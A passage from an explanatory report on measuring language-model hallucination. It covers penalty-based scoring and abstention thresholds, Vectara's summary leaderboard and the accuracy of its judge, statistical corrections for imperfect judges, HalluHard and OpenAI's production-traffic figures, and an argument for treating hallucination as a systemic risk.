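The larger models were overconfident when wrong answers carried a high penalty. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining from every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, even though its instructions were to answer only when it was more than 75% confident.

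### Do models follow the rule?

An open rubric can work only if models adjust to the threshold it states. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested this on 12 versions of four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average to 91%.

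The threshold itself had almost no effect. With the extra line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when abstention should have risen or stayed the same. Without the line, abstention fell by 5.5 points. Moon also gave the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold, but the threshold still barely changed their decisions. A reader who saw only the abstention rate could have mistaken the models' response to wording for caution.

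Larger models do somewhat better. The four models in the SimpleQA experiment abstained more as the threshold rose, in all cases but one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found the same for Google's Gemma 3 27B. But Moon notes that in earlier work GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also found that models kept answering hard questions as the penalty rose, until their scores were strongly negative. *Honesty over Accuracy* describes leading models as "effectively penalty-blind" when the penalty appears only in the prompt.

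Training helps, but it has not yet produced the single adaptable model that open rubrics are meant to reward. In the *Honesty over Accuracy* experiments, models trained for one fixed penalty outperformed a model trained to handle several. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to abstain according to the stated threshold, and at a threshold of 75% it answered only 1% of questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised that share to at least 93%. A hospital or law firm could accidentally undo such training by asking for short answers.

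Software outside the model can also apply the threshold, by withholding any answer whose estimated chance of being right falls below it. At a 50% threshold, this scored better than the "I abstain" line for all 12 of Moon's small models. However, the estimates did not always work on new material. When Moon adjusted them on one set of trivia questions and used them on another with a 75% threshold, the system did worse than if it had abstained from every question. An institution would therefore need checked examples of its own questions before relying on such a filter.

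### Who would set the penalty?

Kalai and colleagues do not say who should set the penalty for medicine or law. They acknowledge that harm depends on context, since overstating an elevator's capacity limit is worse than making up an acronym or making a small mistake while helping a student study. The OpenAI preprint calls penalties based on real harm impractical because they would differ by problem, application and group of users. It argues that a test can use arbitrary or even random thresholds as long as they are stated.

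A benchmark can reasonably test a range of penalties without deciding which is right, but a hospital has to choose one. If it judged a wrong dose as bad as 99 right doses are good, the threshold would be 99%, well above the 90% at which all four leading models were already overconfident. The same model might also help draft a leaflet, where a penalty of 1 could be enough. Users rarely state a threshold in their prompts, so the developer's default level of caution applies to both tasks unless the hospital or its software supplier changes it.

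The choice also affects which model looks best, as the AA-Omniscience rankings show, so a developer has a commercial interest in the number. Hospitals, courts and professional bodies are better placed to judge the harm, but they would need error rates measured on their own kinds of questions. *UtilityBench* (2026) is an attempt to measure how useful models are when errors cause different amounts of harm.

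### Has anyone adopted it?

Researchers have adopted penalties for wrong answers faster than the main leaderboards have. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), for example, scores models by their average points at fixed thresholds, with abstention worth zero. AA-Omniscience, a widely reported test, penalizes errors in its net score, and Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 as a source for that measure. But the AA-Omniscience prompt is not a full open rubric, because it includes only the fact that a wrong answer is worse than abstaining, not the size of the penalty.

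Right-or-wrong grading remains common in other benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists several tests that count only whether the first attempt is correct, including a multilingual knowledge test and one on interpreting images. So developers can still raise many of their published scores by having models guess.

OpenAI, where three of the four authors work or have worked, released GPT-5.5 two days after the *Nature* paper appeared and more than seven months after the preprint. Live in the Future, a technology site, reported that the model set a record for accuracy on AA-Omniscience at 57%. The site also reported a conditional hallucination rate of nearly 90%, which means that when the model didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer nearly 90% of the time instead of declining to answer. It therefore answered more than a third of all questions wrongly.

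Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which Artificial Analysis tested later in 2026, guesses far less. Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that its conditional rate was the lowest of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. A developer can evidently reduce guessing even though many mainstream tests still reward it.

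## Vectara's leaderboard: checking summaries against their source

AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA are closed-book tests, but many businesses give a model a document, such as a contract or a technical manual, and ask for a summary. Vectara, a company that sells tools that detect and correct hallucinations, has run a public leaderboard for this task since 2023.

### How Vectara calculates the rate

Vectara gives each model an article and tells it to write a summary no longer than a fifth of the original, using only the information in the article and inferring nothing. A judge model called HHEM (the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model), which Vectara built for this purpose, then compares the summary with the article and gives it a score from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and the published rate is the share of summaries that do.

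Vectara scores each summary as a whole, so a summary with one wrong date counts the same as one with ten invented facts. It leaves refusals out of the calculation, so here too a model can lower its hallucination rate by declining difficult articles. Vectara also publishes an "answer rate" to expose this, and its list of the top 25 models included only those that summarized at least 95% of the articles.

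A model could also score well by copying sentences out of the article. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this weakness and point out that the test does not measure whether a summary is useful.

Vectara has a commercial interest in the results. It sells access to HHEM and to a "hallucination corrector", and high published hallucination rates make both look more necessary. It recommended both products at the end of the post that announced the current leaderboard. However, Vectara researchers co-wrote two of the studies that exposed HHEM's weaknesses.

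### Longer articles, higher rates

The original leaderboard used about 1,000 articles from sources such as CNN and Wikipedia, with a median length of 217 words. By 2025 the best models had similar scores near the top. In November 2025 Vectara switched to more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), on subjects including law, medicine and finance. It classed about half of them as highly complex, including a manual explaining how an electronic device starts up.

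Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate at launch, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, Google's flagship at the time, had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Their developers have since released newer models.

Vectara describes the new rates as "much higher than before" and attributes the rise to the longer and harder articles. But it also changed the prompt and the judge, replacing a free, open version of HHEM with the commercial version. The gap between a model's old and new scores therefore can't show how much difference the articles made.

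Comparisons within the new set are more informative because the prompt and the judge stay the same. Rates were consistently higher on complex articles than on simple ones, and they generally rose with length. Some of that rise occurs because longer articles allow longer summaries, which contain more claims that could be wrong. If each claim has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a summary with five claims has about a 2.5% chance of containing an error, and one with 40 claims has about an 18% chance. The judge may also make more mistakes on long texts, which would change the measured rate even if the model's accuracy stayed the same.

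A closed-book test can reveal little about how faithfully a model summarizes. Gemini 3 Pro did poorly on Vectara's articles in the same month that it took the lead on AA-Omniscience's net score. GPT-5 and Grok 4, which were at or near the top for accuracy in the original AA-Omniscience paper, also did poorly on Vectara's articles. A law firm that chose a model for its knowledge could therefore get worse summaries than a much cheaper model would produce. Knowledgeable models may do worse because they have more true background detail to add, which Vectara's instructions forbid, but the leaderboard can't confirm this because it doesn't separate true additions from false ones.

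### Checking the detector against people

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) tested HHEM and other detectors against human judgment in *FaithBench*. They took summaries by ten models from Vectara's original leaderboard and kept the articles on which five popular detectors disagreed most. Eleven people, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, then marked every doubtful passage. On the 660 summaries in the first version, the best detector had a balanced accuracy of 58%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad summaries a detector catches and the share of good ones it passes, so random guessing scores 50%.

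Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) expanded the set to 750 summaries for the final version and tested more detectors. The best scored 62%, HHEM-2.1 scored 55% and its open version 52%. For nine of the 13 detectors, more than 70% of the mistakes were clear hallucinations that the detector missed.

These figures understate how well the detectors work in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose hard cases, which they found using five detectors, including the open version of HHEM. On three other sets of human-labeled summaries, Tamber and colleagues measured that version's balanced accuracy at 64% to 77%. That is still far from reliable, although GPT-4o, a much larger model, averaged only 77% across those three sets and the hard cases, even with its best prompt.

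Because people define hallucination differently, the FaithBench annotators used three labels:

- "Unwanted" hallucinations contradict the article, or add something that is neither supported by it nor true.
- "Benign" hallucinations are missing from the article but true or reasonable, so a reader might welcome them.
- "Questionable" cases are those on which people may differ.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted hallucinations in 48% of its summaries, which tied it for third place among the ten models. When the count included all three labels, its rate rose to 83% and it fell to seventh. GPT-4o's rate rose from 40% to 67%. These rates are far higher than they would be on typical articles.

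Tamber and colleagues tried to build a better judge, called FaithJudge. It gives the judge model other summaries of the same article, with the hallucinations people marked in them, before the model assesses a new summary. With nine such examples, OpenAI's o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84% on FaithBench's clear cases, compared with at most 69% without them. It caught 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations (81%) and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 good ones (13%). It also flagged 34 of the 84 benign cases, so it applied neither a strict nor a lenient definition consistently.

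FaithJudge ranked the ten models much as the human annotators did, putting only six of the 45 pairs in the opposite order. Vectara's leaderboard reversed 16, and a random order would reverse about 22. But ranking the models by the rates in the FaithBench paper reverses only five pairs from Vectara's order. The two papers combined the annotators' labels differently, and Vectara's ranking may have changed between them, so it is hard to say how far the original leaderboard's order could be trusted, especially for models with similar rates.

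FaithJudge's main drawback is that someone must first label several summaries of every article, so it suits a fixed set of test articles, but a company can't use it to check summaries of documents that arrive each day. Unlike Vectara's main leaderboard, FaithJudge's own leaderboard also includes question answering and descriptions of businesses written from raw data. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports hallucination rates on that leaderboard of 15.9% for GPT-4o and 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

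### People miss hallucinations too

All these accuracy figures are calculated as if the human labels were correct, but the FaithBench annotators often disagreed. Bao and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. After the annotators had discussed their differences, agreement was 0.75 for summaries that were either clearly sound or clearly bad, and 0.58 when questionable cases were a separate category. When they worked alone, it was sometimes as low as 0.

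In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) re-examined the labels in two older sets of news summaries, SummEval and QAGS-C. They had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash look for hallucinations in each summary, quote the first one they found and give a reason. Two of the researchers then reviewed cases in which the models and the original label did not all agree: all 41 in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

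Working independently, the two reviewers agreed on 88% of the QAGS-C cases and 83% of the SummEval cases. When both models contradicted the original label, the final decision agreed with the models in 71% of cases in QAGS-C and 87% in SummEval. In SummEval, both models flagged 34 summaries that the original annotators had passed, and the reviewers accepted all 34 as hallucinations. The share of summaries labeled as hallucinated rose from 18.4% to 20.5% in SummEval and from 51.9% to 56.2% in QAGS-C.

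The new labels also raised the models' measured accuracy as judges. On QAGS-C, Gemini's rose from 88% to 96%, although its answers had not changed.

The study probably overstates how often the models were right. The reviewers had no experience with hallucination research, and they could see the models' explanations, which may have persuaded them. If they still disagreed after discussion, the label was settled by a majority vote in which each of the two models had a vote. The researchers also never checked cases where the models and the original label agreed, so any hallucination they all missed went undetected. A fairer test would show reviewers the quoted passages without revealing who had flagged them.

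The labels in another dataset, RAGTruth, also appear to have missed hallucinations. A later team that relabeled the material found 1.68 times as many, according to a summary by OpenTrain, even though the two original annotators had given the same verdict on 91.8% of responses, as Greyling reports. Two annotators can agree because they both overlooked the same error. This matters for Vectara's original leaderboard because Vectara trained the open version of HHEM partly on RAGTruth, and a detector can learn to pass the kinds of error its training labels missed.

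### Why a low rate can consist mostly of false alarms

Suppose 2% of a model's summaries are bad, and the judge catches 80% of the bad ones but wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 summaries, 20 are bad, and the judge flags 16 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 good ones. That makes 65 flagged summaries, about three-quarters of which are good. The reported rate is therefore 6.5%, more than three times the true rate.

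The table applies the same judge to models with different true rates.

| True rate | Reported rate | Share of flagged summaries that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 9% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 36% |
| 2% | 6.5% | 75% |
| 1% | 5.75% | 86% |

At a true rate of 20%, the missed hallucinations and the false alarms cancel out. The judge undercounts hallucinations when the true rate is higher and overcounts them when it is lower. The reported rate can't fall below 5%, even for a model that never hallucinates. If a developer halved its model's true rate from 2% to 1%, the reported rate would drop by less than one percentage point.

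Testing more articles doesn't solve this. With 7,700 summaries, the margin of error from sampling is only about half a percentage point on a rate of 6.5%, but the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes however many summaries it checks. The reported rate can therefore be wrong by more than the margin of error suggests.

Rankings can also change if the judge wrongly flags some writing styles more often than others. Suppose the judge catches 80% of unfaithful summaries. A model with a true rate of 2% stays close to the article's wording, so the judge wrongly flags only 2% of its good summaries, and its reported rate is about 3.6%. A second model has a true rate of 1% but paraphrases freely. The judge wrongly flags 5% of its good summaries, so its reported rate is 5.75% and it ranks lower despite being more faithful. A judge may also miss the same kinds of errors that the models it grades make,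 which would leave those errors uncounted.

The published results limit how common false alarms can be. HHEM flagged only 3.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's summaries, so it can't have wrongly flagged more than that, and the 5% in the example is too high for this model. FaithJudge had a 13% false-alarm rate on FaithBench, but its rate must be much lower on its own leaderboard, where it flagged only 6.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses. Nearly all of the summaries HHEM flagged could still be false alarms, and the 3.3% figure doesn't limit how many hallucinations HHEM could have missed.

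This problem probably affects closed-book tests less, because short answers are easier to judge. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the judge models for AA-Omniscience and two other tests. Most models' scores on its overall Intelligence Index changed by less than a point, although one rose by 2.7 points. Artificial Analysis updated another test in the index at the same time, so these changes may not all come from the new judges.

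### Correcting the rate with human labels

If the judge's error rates are known, its bias can be removed. Let *r* be the true rate, *s* the share of bad summaries the judge catches and *f* the share of good ones it wrongly flags. The reported rate is then *s* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*), and solving for *r* gives:

*r* = (reported rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the example, this is (6.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), which is 2%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for judge models. To estimate *s* and *f*, people label a sample of summaries that the judge has also assessed.

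*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested the correction in simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 human-labeled ones. The simulated judge accepted 90% of right answers and rejected 70% of wrong ones. The 95% confidence interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time with the correction and almost never without it.

But the correction makes the estimate less precise, most of all when hallucinations are rare. Suppose people label 200 bad and 200 good summaries to estimate the error rates in the example. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then gives a margin of about 4 percentage points around the corrected rate of 2%, so the true rate could be anything from zero to 6%. Almost all the uncertainty comes from *f*. Labeling 2,000 good summaries instead of 200 would narrow the margin to about 1.5 points.

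Those people could get a better estimate by ignoring the judge and labeling 400 of the model's summaries chosen at random, which would measure a 2% rate to within about 1.4 points. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge beats human labeling alone, given the same number of human labels and unlimited judge verdicts. A judge that is right 90% of the time on both good and bad answers is worth using only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. At a true rate of 2%, the judge would have to be right about 98% of the time on both. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, was good enough to beat human labeling, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

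A weak judge makes the correction unstable because the formula divides by *s* − *f*. HHEM-2.1's balanced accuracy of 55% on FaithBench implies that *s* − *f* is only about 0.11. Dividing by such a small number would magnify any error in the reported rate or in *f* about nine times.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes an alternative called PPI++. It starts with the hallucination rate that people found in a labeled sample of one model's output, then adjusts it according to whether the judge flags a larger or smaller share of the full test than of the sample. This requires a new human-labeled sample for each model, which is expensive for a leaderboard that has covered more than 130 models. The 1978 formula can reuse one sample for all of them, but only if the judge makes the same errors on every model's writing. Lee and colleagues show that the 1978 formula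 also stays accurate when hallucinations are more common in the labeled sample than in the test, which can bias the basic version of PPI++.

Neither method can rely on a detector's accuracy as measured on another benchmark. Belikova and Rykov compared how such benchmarks obtain their errors, what kinds they include and what unit of text they mark. Some collect errors that models made naturally, while others insert errors on purpose, and a detector that finds the inserted ones may miss the natural ones. In one of their examples, the same prediction scored from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the benchmark marked and scored errors by character, word, entity or sentence.

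They also scored each human annotator like a detector, by comparing that person's markings with the majority view of the others. The annotators averaged only 0.29 out of 1 when the boundaries had to match exactly, but 0.65 when partial overlap counted. A detector may therefore score low because it marked a slightly different phrase.

A hospital that wants to know how often a model distorts its discharge summaries would need its own staff to label a sample of them, with a written rule for how to label details that are true but not in the record. Even then, a corrected rate only estimates how often the staff would have found a hallucination. If they missed the same share as RAGTruth's original annotators apparently did, a corrected rate of 2% would mean a true rate of about 3.4%.

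## Long answers and everyday use: HalluHard and the developers' own figures

Vectara counts whole summaries, but most tests of longer answers count individual claims, which makes the error rates in those tests look lower. If each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, an answer with 30 claims has a 26% chance of containing at least one error. To keep that chance below 5%, a model could get no more than about one claim in 600 wrong.

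If errors cluster while the error rate per claim stays at 1%, fewer than 26% of answers contain an error. A hundred answers of 30 claims each would contain about 30 wrong claims, and if those always came in threes, only about 10 answers would contain an error. But clustering can also mean that one error causes others. If first errors stay as common as before, about 26 of the hundred answers still contain an error, but those answers contain more errors each, and the error rate per claim rises above 1%.

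### HalluHard

Leading models do well on older tests of long answers, which mostly cover well-documented subjects. On LongFact, which asks for detailed accounts of people, places and concepts, GPT-5 models got only about 1% of claims wrong, even without web search. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) built *HALLUHARD* to stay difficult for models that can search.

HalluHard begins with 950 questions: 250 each on legal cases, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. In one legal question, a mechanic is accused of assault. The night before, he had said he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away, and the question is whether a court should admit testimony about that statement. Half of the research questions are based on papers with only 5 to 30 citations. Another language model generates two follow-up questions in the role of the user, so each conversation has three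 answers. The model being tested must cite sources for its factual claims.

A judge based on GPT-5-mini extracts the cited claims, searches for each source and reads the full text where it can, including PDFs. It checks whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model claimed that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the SimpleQA paper, which is real but requires answers that do not change over time.

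To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues judged up to five claims per answer in 100 conversations per subject. Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the team judged each of those as a whole and counted it as a hallucination if it installed, imported or called something that does not exist.

| | Legal cases (claims) | Research (claims) | Medical guidelines (claims) | Programming (answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
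| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 33% | 30% | 29% | 29% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, web search | 36% | 53% | 49% | 16% |

The headline hallucination rates are averages of the four columns. Claude averaged 60% without search and 30% with it, while GPT-5.2 averaged 54% and 38%. Three of the columns are rates per claim and the fourth is a rate per answer, so the separate columns are more informative than the averages. Search helped both models a great deal with research and medical guidelines. On legal cases, it helped Claude less and did not help GPT-5.2.

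With search, the models mostly cited real sources but still misreported them. On research questions, GPT-5.2's share of claims with a faulty reference fell from 28% to 6%, but its share of claims not supported by the cited source fell only from 74% to 52%. Claude's share of unsupported claims fell further, from 84% to 30%. Fan and colleagues note that the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, and that Claude cited more encyclopedias while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. A reader who checked only whether each reference was genuine would miss about three-quarters of Claude's remaining hallucinations and nearly nine-tenths of GPT-5.2's.

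These rates count true statements with faulty citations as hallucinations, so a third or more of what the models wrote was not necessarily false. Under the judge's instructions for legal cases, a citation fails if the year, court or page number is wrong, and a claim fails if the source supports only part of it. That standard is sensible for a court filing but harsh for a casual question. The judge also ignored claims without a citation, so the rates leave out any that were false.

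Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking the judge on more than 120 claims from ten research answers. The judge agreed with them on 97% of the references and 88% of the decisions about content. The students agreed with each other on about 93% of each.

More reasoning did not reliably reduce hallucination. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell from 46% with no reasoning to 26% at the highest setting, but Claude's stayed at about 45% from low effort to high. Claude made more cited claims at high effort, so the number of wrong claims in the sample rose from about 550 to about 650.

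Fan and colleagues also asked models 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and others about real but obscure ones. Models were more likely to abstain when the item was invented. PhantomBench found little difference between the two, perhaps because its invented names were more convincing.

### One error after another

On the legal, research and medical questions, hallucination rates tended to rise over the three answers. Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes. On research questions, between 4% and 20% of the faulty references in first answers reappeared later, depending on the model. But most did not reappear, and rates may have risen because the follow-up questions were harder. Rates fell in programming, where the follow-ups narrowed the task.

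*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) looked for a similar effect within single answers. The study covers open models from the Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama 3 families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. None is a leading commercial model, and all wrote in English, from memory and without step-by-step reasoning. A Claude model with web search split most answers into claims and labeled each claim supported or unsupported.

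The figures for consecutive claims come from four Qwen3 models. With the largest, which has 8 billion parameters, 29% of claims were unsupported when the previous claim was supported, and 50% when it was not. With the smallest, the figures were 74% and 80%. Chakrabarti used only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, to reduce the effect of topics on which a model was entirely accurate or entirely inaccurate. Gaps in a model's information could still explain part of the link between consecutive unsupported claims, since a model with no information about someone's childhood may get several claims about it wrong in a row.

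An experiment by Chakrabarti gives better evidence that errors cause further errors. Chakrabarti used a larger model from the same family to find points where the smaller model's word probabilities differed sharply from the larger model's, then reduced the spread of the disagreement at those points while keeping its average the same. This cut the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. Chakrabarti calls the result a ceiling because it depends on having a better model available. Some of the gain may come from the larger model's knowledge.

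Bigger models made fewer errors overall, although the paper's title suggests that they are less reliable. On one set of prompts, the largest Qwen3 model got about 11% of claims wrong at the start of an answer and roughly 28% at the end. The smallest model's error rate rose from 63% to about 72%.

For a model that gets only 1% of claims wrong, a link between errors as strong as the 8-billion-parameter model's would hardly change the share of answers that contain an error. If an error made the next claim 1.7 times as likely to be wrong, and the overall rate stayed at 1%, about 26% of 30-claim answers would still contain an error. That share would fall to 10% only if the claim after an error were wrong about two-thirds of the time. But the link grew stronger with size among the Qwen3 models, so it may be stronger still in leading models.

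Later errors are also harder to detect from the model's own uncertainty. Semantic entropy, a common detector, measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it responds to the same prompt repeatedly. Its scores were about 30% lower for errors that directly followed another error than for the first error in a run, although the later errors were nearly four times as numerous.

### What OpenAI measured in ChatGPT

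Most chatbot users do not ask for exact citations to case law, so HalluHard is a poor guide to everyday error rates. Developers can measure those rates using their own traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, describes a test on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A grader model with web access checked the answers for minor and major factual errors. The results below come from OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, which covers tests where the models answering the prompts could also use the web.

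| | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 (its predecessor) | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 Main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o (its predecessor) | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

GPT-5 Thinking gave almost as many correct claims per answer as o3, so it did not cut its errors mainly by saying less.

Its two error rates are similar in size, but one is the share of claims that were wrong and the other, 4.8%, is the share of answers with at least one major error. An average answer had about 7.5 claims, of which about 0.34 were wrong. If errors were independent, about 29% of answers would contain at least one. The 4.8% is lower because it excludes minor errors, and perhaps also because errors cluster in the same answers. The share of answers with any error could be anywhere from 4.8% to about 34%.

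OpenAI had people judge claims extracted by the grader, and their judgments matched the grader's 75% of the time. After inspecting the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to find more genuine errors than the people did. But if the grader flagged at most 13% of these claims, as it did in the traffic, 25% disagreement would mean that people flagged many claims the grader passed. That would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's conclusion, so the claims in this check were probably not typical of the traffic. If so, the 75% agreement is little help in judging the published rates.

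Outsiders cannot repeat the test, because the conversations, the answers and the grader's verdicts are private. They also have to trust OpenAI's judgment of which prompts are representative. But OpenAI published its grading prompts for LongFact and for FActScore, a test that asks for biographies, so other researchers can try those prompts.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a hallucination rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 with browsing in each of five areas, including legal and regulatory questions. On HalluHard's legal cases, GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search had a rate of 36%. OpenAI's grader looked for factual errors in answers to typical prompts, while HalluHard's judge checked whether each cited authority supported the exact claim. A law firm drafting a brief is working under conditions closer to HalluHard's, but a shopkeeper's question about sales tax is more like the prompts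 OpenAI tested.

### From typical conversations to flagged ones

By July 2026 OpenAI was reporting a different test, based on conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. It measures how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. OpenAI warns that it expects much higher error rates on this test than in ordinary use. The test appears in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and an October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

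Testing a new model on flagged conversations shows whether it repeats known mistakes. But these conversations contain only errors that users noticed, and an unnoticed error is more likely to end up in someone's work. The selection also favors new models over the ones that made the errors. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, but mostly different questions. On the questions the older model got wrong, the newer one will look far better even though the two are equally accurate overall.

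OpenAI also estimates error rates by having a new model rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations, using only those from users who let it use their data to improve its models. It described GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of fabricated facts as very low, but said its judge model was less precise in this category, so more of the flagged replies may be false alarms. When OpenAI tested the method by simulating GPT-5.5 and comparing the results with real traffic, the estimates were off by a median factor of 1.5 across types of misbehavior.

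Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its system card, come from prepared tests, which do not measure how often users meet errors in practice. On a multilingual test of factual knowledge, the model answered about a third of questions correctly, gave wrong answers to 12% and expressed uncertainty on 55%. In another test, it responded honestly to 80% of questions with false premises, compared with 76% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had made that test harder, so the scores are not comparable with those in its earlier system cards. Google's FACTS suite also consists of prepared tests and has the same limitation.

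### Have the rates fallen?

The safest comparisons are between models given the same version of a test. In the table below, the LongFact and FActScore figures come from Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers, and the December 2025 figures come from AIgazine, a news site.

| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT prompts, August 2025 (wrong claims) | o3: 12.7% | GPT-5 Thinking: 4.5% |
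| LongFact, two sets (wrong claims) | o3: 4.5% and 5.1% | GPT-5 Thinking: 0.7% and 0.8% |
| FActScore (wrong claims) | o3: 5.7% | GPT-5 Thinking: 1.0% |
| SimpleQA without web search (wrong answers) | o3: 46% | GPT-5 Thinking: 40% |
| ChatGPT prompts, December 2025 (wrong claims) | GPT-5 Thinking: 1.1% | GPT-5.2 Thinking: 0.8% |
| HalluHard without web search (average) | GPT-5 Thinking: 65% | GPT-5.2 Thinking: 54% |

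All of these rates fell, but by very different amounts. From o3 to GPT-5 Thinking, the error rate dropped by about 84% on LongFact but only 13% on SimpleQA. The gains were largest in long answers about well-documented subjects and smallest in recalling obscure facts from memory.

Newer models have not always hallucinated less. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more* reports that on PersonQA, OpenAI's internal test about people, o4-mini hallucinated in 48% of its responses, three times as often as the earlier o1. On the December 2025 version of the ChatGPT test, GPT-5.1 Thinking got 1.5% of its claims wrong, more than the model it replaced.

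Comparing results from different versions of a test can mislead, as OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 Thinking show. The model's reported share of wrong claims fell from 4.5% in August 2025 to 1.1% in December, while its share of answers with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. OpenAI may have updated the model in between, but an update alone probably would not have moved the two rates so far in opposite directions. A change in the prompts, the grader or the method of splitting answers into claims is more likely. GPT-5.2's share of wrong claims, 0.8%, was 27% lower than GPT-5 Thinking's on the December version, but would appear 82% lower if compared with the August figure. OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as on par with its predecessors or slightly better.

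In 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 on the flagged conversations, and that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol. These results suggest further progress, though the way OpenAI chose the conversations may exaggerate it. They can't be combined with the 2025 percentages, which come from different conversations, and Artificial Analysis and Vectara have also replaced their questions or articles. Error rates on everyday questions have probably fallen since o3, but it is unclear how far they had fallen by late 2026.

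## Do different models make the same mistakes? The argument for systemic risk

Lower error rates help each user, but they do not show whether the remaining errors are independent. If one law firm in a thousand gets a rule wrong, its opponents and the courts can correct it, but if all thousand make the same mistake, nobody has the right answer to compare it with.

### Five conditions

The argument that hallucination is a systemic risk has five premises, which double as conditions to check in any particular field:

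1. Wide reach: many institutions depend on the same few models.
2. Shared failure: the models go wrong on the same items, so a second model gives little protection.
3. Weak checking: people accept the output without looking closely enough to catch the errors.
4. Onward spread: the errors pass into later work, such as a medical record or a published article.
5. Difficult reversal: once there, the errors are hard to find and remove.

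Errors can cause harm in two ways. They can coincide, which requires wide reach, shared failure and weak checking. A single error can also travel, which requires weak checking, onward spread and difficult reversal, but not a second model. A field could therefore have a systemic problem without meeting all five conditions.

In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) propose four criteria for systemic risk. They draw on finance and other fields, and are partly responding to definitions in EU law that they consider narrow. The criteria are the scale of the harm, collective harm that exceeds the sum of individual harms, possible irreversibility, and complexity, meaning connections through which one failure can cause others. Scale resembles wide reach, irreversibility resembles difficult reversal, and complexity covers onward spread and part of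 shared failure. Collective harm is not one of the five conditions because it is the result they are supposed to produce. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh have no criterion that matches weak checking, although much of the opposing case depends on it.

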